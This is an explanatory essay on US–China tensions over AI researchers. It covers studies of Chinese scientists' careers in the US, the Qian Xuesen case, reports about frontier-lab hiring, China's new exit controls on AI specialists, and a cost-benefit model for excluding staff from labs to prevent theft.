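- Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter US doctoral programmes after 2016, and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11 percent.
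- Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. They compared 35,140 life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The first group's papers fell by only 2.1 percent relative to the second's, but citations of those papers fell by 10.1 percent.
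- Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 scientists who had written papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 who had not. The first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year after 2018. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others.

Many scientists in the study by Li and colleagues changed topics, which on average reduced their loss of funding. Changing topics didn't help scientists of Asian descent or those in the most sensitive fields.

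In the study by Flynn and colleagues, the decline began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and extended to ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and to probable Chinese Americans. Flynn and colleagues attribute it mainly to a feeling of hostility rather than to any particular rule. If they are right, a rule against a few hundred Chinese citizens could deter many people it doesn't cover, and repealing it might not bring them back.

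These results may not carry over to frontier labs, which don't depend on federal grants and pay far more than universities. A computer scientist who joins a secretive lab may also stop publishing, and would then look like a loss in the studies by Flynn and by Li. Sim and Hong (2025), cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that tensions with China made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in the private sector work harder. That could be because they feared for their jobs, which should concern employers, but it isn't evidence of lower output.

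Universities also kept hiring. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States, about half of whom had started since 2018. The study treats the shortage of longer-serving professors as a sign that many had left, but rapid hiring would produce the same pattern.

### Qian Xuesen

Opponents of exclusion often cite Qian Xuesen, who came to the United States from China in 1935 to study. He became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and did secret work for the US military during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

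The next year, the government withdrew his security clearance, alleging that he had been a communist in the 1930s. Qian denied it, and prosecutors never charged him with spying. He decided to leave for China, but officials seized his papers, held him for about two weeks and then kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 the United States deported him, around the time that China released captured American airmen. He then led China's missile programme, which fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, and helped launch the country's first satellite in 1970.

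Qian's case shows that pushing out one expert can help a rival a great deal, but not how often this happens, because people remember Qian for what he did afterwards and have forgotten others who went home and achieved little. It is also hard to say how much later China would have had missiles without him, because the Soviet Union supplied missiles and engineers in the late 1950s and other Western-trained scientists worked on the programme.

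The five-year delay didn't work as intended. Some of what Qian knew about American rockets was surely out of date by 1955, but he could still train engineers and organise a large research programme. Similarly, a lab can wait for a departing researcher's secrets to go out of date, but the researcher will still leave with their skills.

The case is about removing someone who already had access, so it is weaker evidence on whether to grant access in the first place. Someone who favours exclusion could argue that the mistake was giving Qian a clearance, but without it the United States would have lost his wartime work as well as whatever he might have done for it after 1950.

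### Does Anthropic avoid hiring Chinese people?

Most of the evidence about careers inside frontier labs comes from individual statements. Yao Shunyu, who worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025. He said he left partly because of what he saw as the company's anti-China statements, according to VietTimes, which drew on the *South China Morning Post*. Anthropic had called China an "adversarial nation" that September, when it extended its sales ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

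Yao also had other reasons for leaving, so his departure doesn't show that the statements alone would drive people out. Anthropic lost him, but the United States didn't, since he went to another American company. A different researcher, also called Yao Shunyu and easily confused with him, did take his expertise to China when he left OpenAI for Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist.

Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised AI companies' security, said in a podcast released in late 2026 that Anthropic doesn't like hiring Chinese people and that OpenAI, its competitor, has far more Chinese staff. He was not describing a written policy. Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment.

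VietTimes cites a report by the Chinese news site Tech Planet that several graduates of Huazhong University of Science and Technology joined Anthropic in 2026. These hires rule out a complete ban on people educated in China, but Anthropic could still prefer other candidates. Checking for such a preference would require knowing how many qualified Chinese candidates applied to each lab and how many got offers. If Anthropic did reject people for being Chinese, it would risk breaking the law on national-origin discrimination.

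Suspicion also comes from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said in October that he was 90 percent sure China had spies in the leading American AI companies. Critics called this irresponsible. A colleague from China might reasonably wonder who he had in mind, even though American citizens have also spied for China.

### How China keeps its researchers

China has tightened its own controls on people who work in AI, beginning with informal ones. It had long held the passports of some academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies, according to Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports too. The stated reason was their possible access to state or commercial secrets, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs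 from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

Around the same time, the authorities advised leading AI executives not to travel to the United States. They worried that the executives might reveal technical information, that American companies might obtain valuable technology, or that the US government might detain someone as a bargaining chip.

China then extended its controls to companies and their money. Meta had agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the deal even though Manus, which began in China, had moved to Singapore. In late April 2026, Chinese agencies also told AI companies including Moonshot and ByteDance to refuse American investment unless they had permission.

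The Manus case resembles the ownership rules that American companies apply to Chinese ones, because in both, the place where a firm is registered isn't decisive. But Anthropic's rule is based on who owns a customer, whereas Beijing was worried about losing the people and technology that had left with Manus. Chinese founders who move abroad now have reason to doubt that the move puts their company outside Beijing's control.

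Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that China had extended its travel controls to leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, requiring them to get official approval before going abroad. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their travel plans. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that officials chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not just by employer or rank. The government had published no list of the jobs covered, so engineers might not know the controls applied to them until they asked to travel.

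Premier Li Qiang then signed a formal regulation on entering and leaving the country, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July and which took effect on 15 September. Under Article 4, as translated by Sinocism, the commerce ministry and other central departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules, such as those on technology exports, in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The clause sets no limit on how long such a ban can last, although bans for most other offences in the article last between six months and three years.

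Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that officials can't use the clause against someone just because of their job or employer. But a columnist quoted by Asia Times emphasises the word "may", which lets officials act before any harm occurs. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese consultancy, had found no detailed rules and no reported use of the clause by 6 November.

The clause is nearly the reverse of the American deemed-export rule, though both can apply even if nobody copies a file. The American rule lets people travel but controls what they learn at work, while the Chinese clause can stop people from leaving the country with what they have learned.

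The clause covers only a citizen who has personally broken a rule, so officials can't use it to punish an engineer's parents or spouse for what the engineer did. The informal controls have no published text, so they may reach further. A man who works on AI at Alibaba could need permission to visit his sister at a lab in California, and she would know that an official might refuse it.

### What the controls do to the argument

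China's controls give some support to the case for nationality restrictions in American labs. The Chinese government evidently believes that researchers take important knowledge with them when they leave, and it is willing to accept drawbacks to prevent this. It might be mistaken, and some of the controls address poaching or detention instead, but it can judge better than outsiders what its researchers know.

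The controls also weaken one of the main fears about Chinese staff, that they will take what they have learned back to China. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to go home if they might not be able to leave again, and that some engineers in China may emigrate before they become important enough for officials to stop them. Both effects would help American labs if the United States let these people in. It is too early to check whether either is happening, because most figures on returns predate the wider controls.

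But the same controls increase the risk that Chinese officials will put pressure on researchers who keep close ties with China. Suppose Lin, the imagined Chinese citizen on a work visa, once worked for an AI company in Beijing. If Lin visits Shanghai, officials could allege that Lin took controlled technology to California and refuse to let Lin leave. They could then offer to drop the matter in return for information about the lab. There is no public case of officials using the new clause this way, but the risk gives labs a reason to ask staff with sensitive access about travel to China, whatever passport they hold.

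### When is it worse to lose someone?

Keeping a researcher carries some risk of theft. Turning the researcher away costs the lab the difference between that person and the next-best candidate, and it may also help the rival. Exclusion is worth it only if

*p × S > V + q × G*

where *p* is the chance that the person steals, *S* is the harm a theft would do, *V* is the value the lab loses by hiring someone else, *q* is how much exclusion raises the chance that the person works for the rival, and *G* is what the rival would gain.

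Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person has a 0.5 percent chance of stealing and that the next-best candidate would be worth $2 million less to the lab. Excluding the person raises the chance that they move to the rival by 20 percentage points, and the rival would gain $5 million from their work. Exclusion then costs $3 million on average, so it is worthwhile only if a theft would do more than $600 million of harm. If the chance of stealing were 3 percent, that threshold would fall to $100 million.

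Access is therefore the most important factor in the calculation that the lab controls. Someone who could copy a leading model's weights might well do $600 million of harm, but the lab would be justified in excluding a person who knows a single method worth $100 million only at the higher chance of stealing. By limiting a person's access, the lab lowers *S* while keeping most of their work and sending nobody to the rival.

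Dismissing a researcher can also do more harm than rejecting an applicant. A rival that hires a rejected applicant gains only a talented employee, because the applicant knows none of the lab's secrets. But a dismissed researcher remembers the lab's methods and might use them at the rival without ever copying a file. Dismissing someone on suspicion alone could therefore cause much of the loss it was meant to prevent, which is a reason to check people carefully before they get access.

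The rival's gain, *G*, can be larger than the value of one person's work. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a 2026 study of nearly 10,000 scientists who returned to China between 2004 and 2022, more than half of them from the United States. Scientists in China who wrote a paper with a returnee saw a citation-based measure of their own work rise by about 8 percent that year and 15 percent three years later. The study covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, but found little or no such effect in the life sciences, so it is uncertain whether AI would follow the same pattern.

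The knowledge returnees pass on is often legal to share and impossible to contain. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the strategic worry is tacit knowledge, such as knowing which research questions are worth asking. Such knowledge made Qian valuable even after five years without access to secrets. This worry is also an argument for restricting people earlier, since someone who never trained in America can't take American experience home. Without a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, Yang Zhilin might have built a weaker company, or he might have learned the same things in Canada.

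The number of researchers matters less than who they are. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) describes the contest for talent as largely zero-sum, since each Chinese-born researcher who comes to America is one fewer for China. The arithmetic is right, but about 37 percent of leading AI researchers already work in Chinese organisations, so one additional capable engineer would hardly change China's position, whereas a researcher who could found the next Moonshot might. Labs and governments are not very good at identifying such researchers in advance.

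Matt Sheehan, who led the follow-up of the 100 researchers, doubts that theft could ever outweigh what Chinese researchers contribute. He told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that they do a quarter to a third of American AI research. This is a strong argument against barring all of them, because the United States would lose their entire contribution to prevent thefts by a few. The argument is much weaker against a rule for the 30 or so people who guard a lab's weights, since the lab could give those jobs to others and keep nearly all of its Chinese researchers. The narrow rule would still do harm if it made the other Chinese researchers feel unwelcome, as many scientists at American universities did even though nobody had investigated them.
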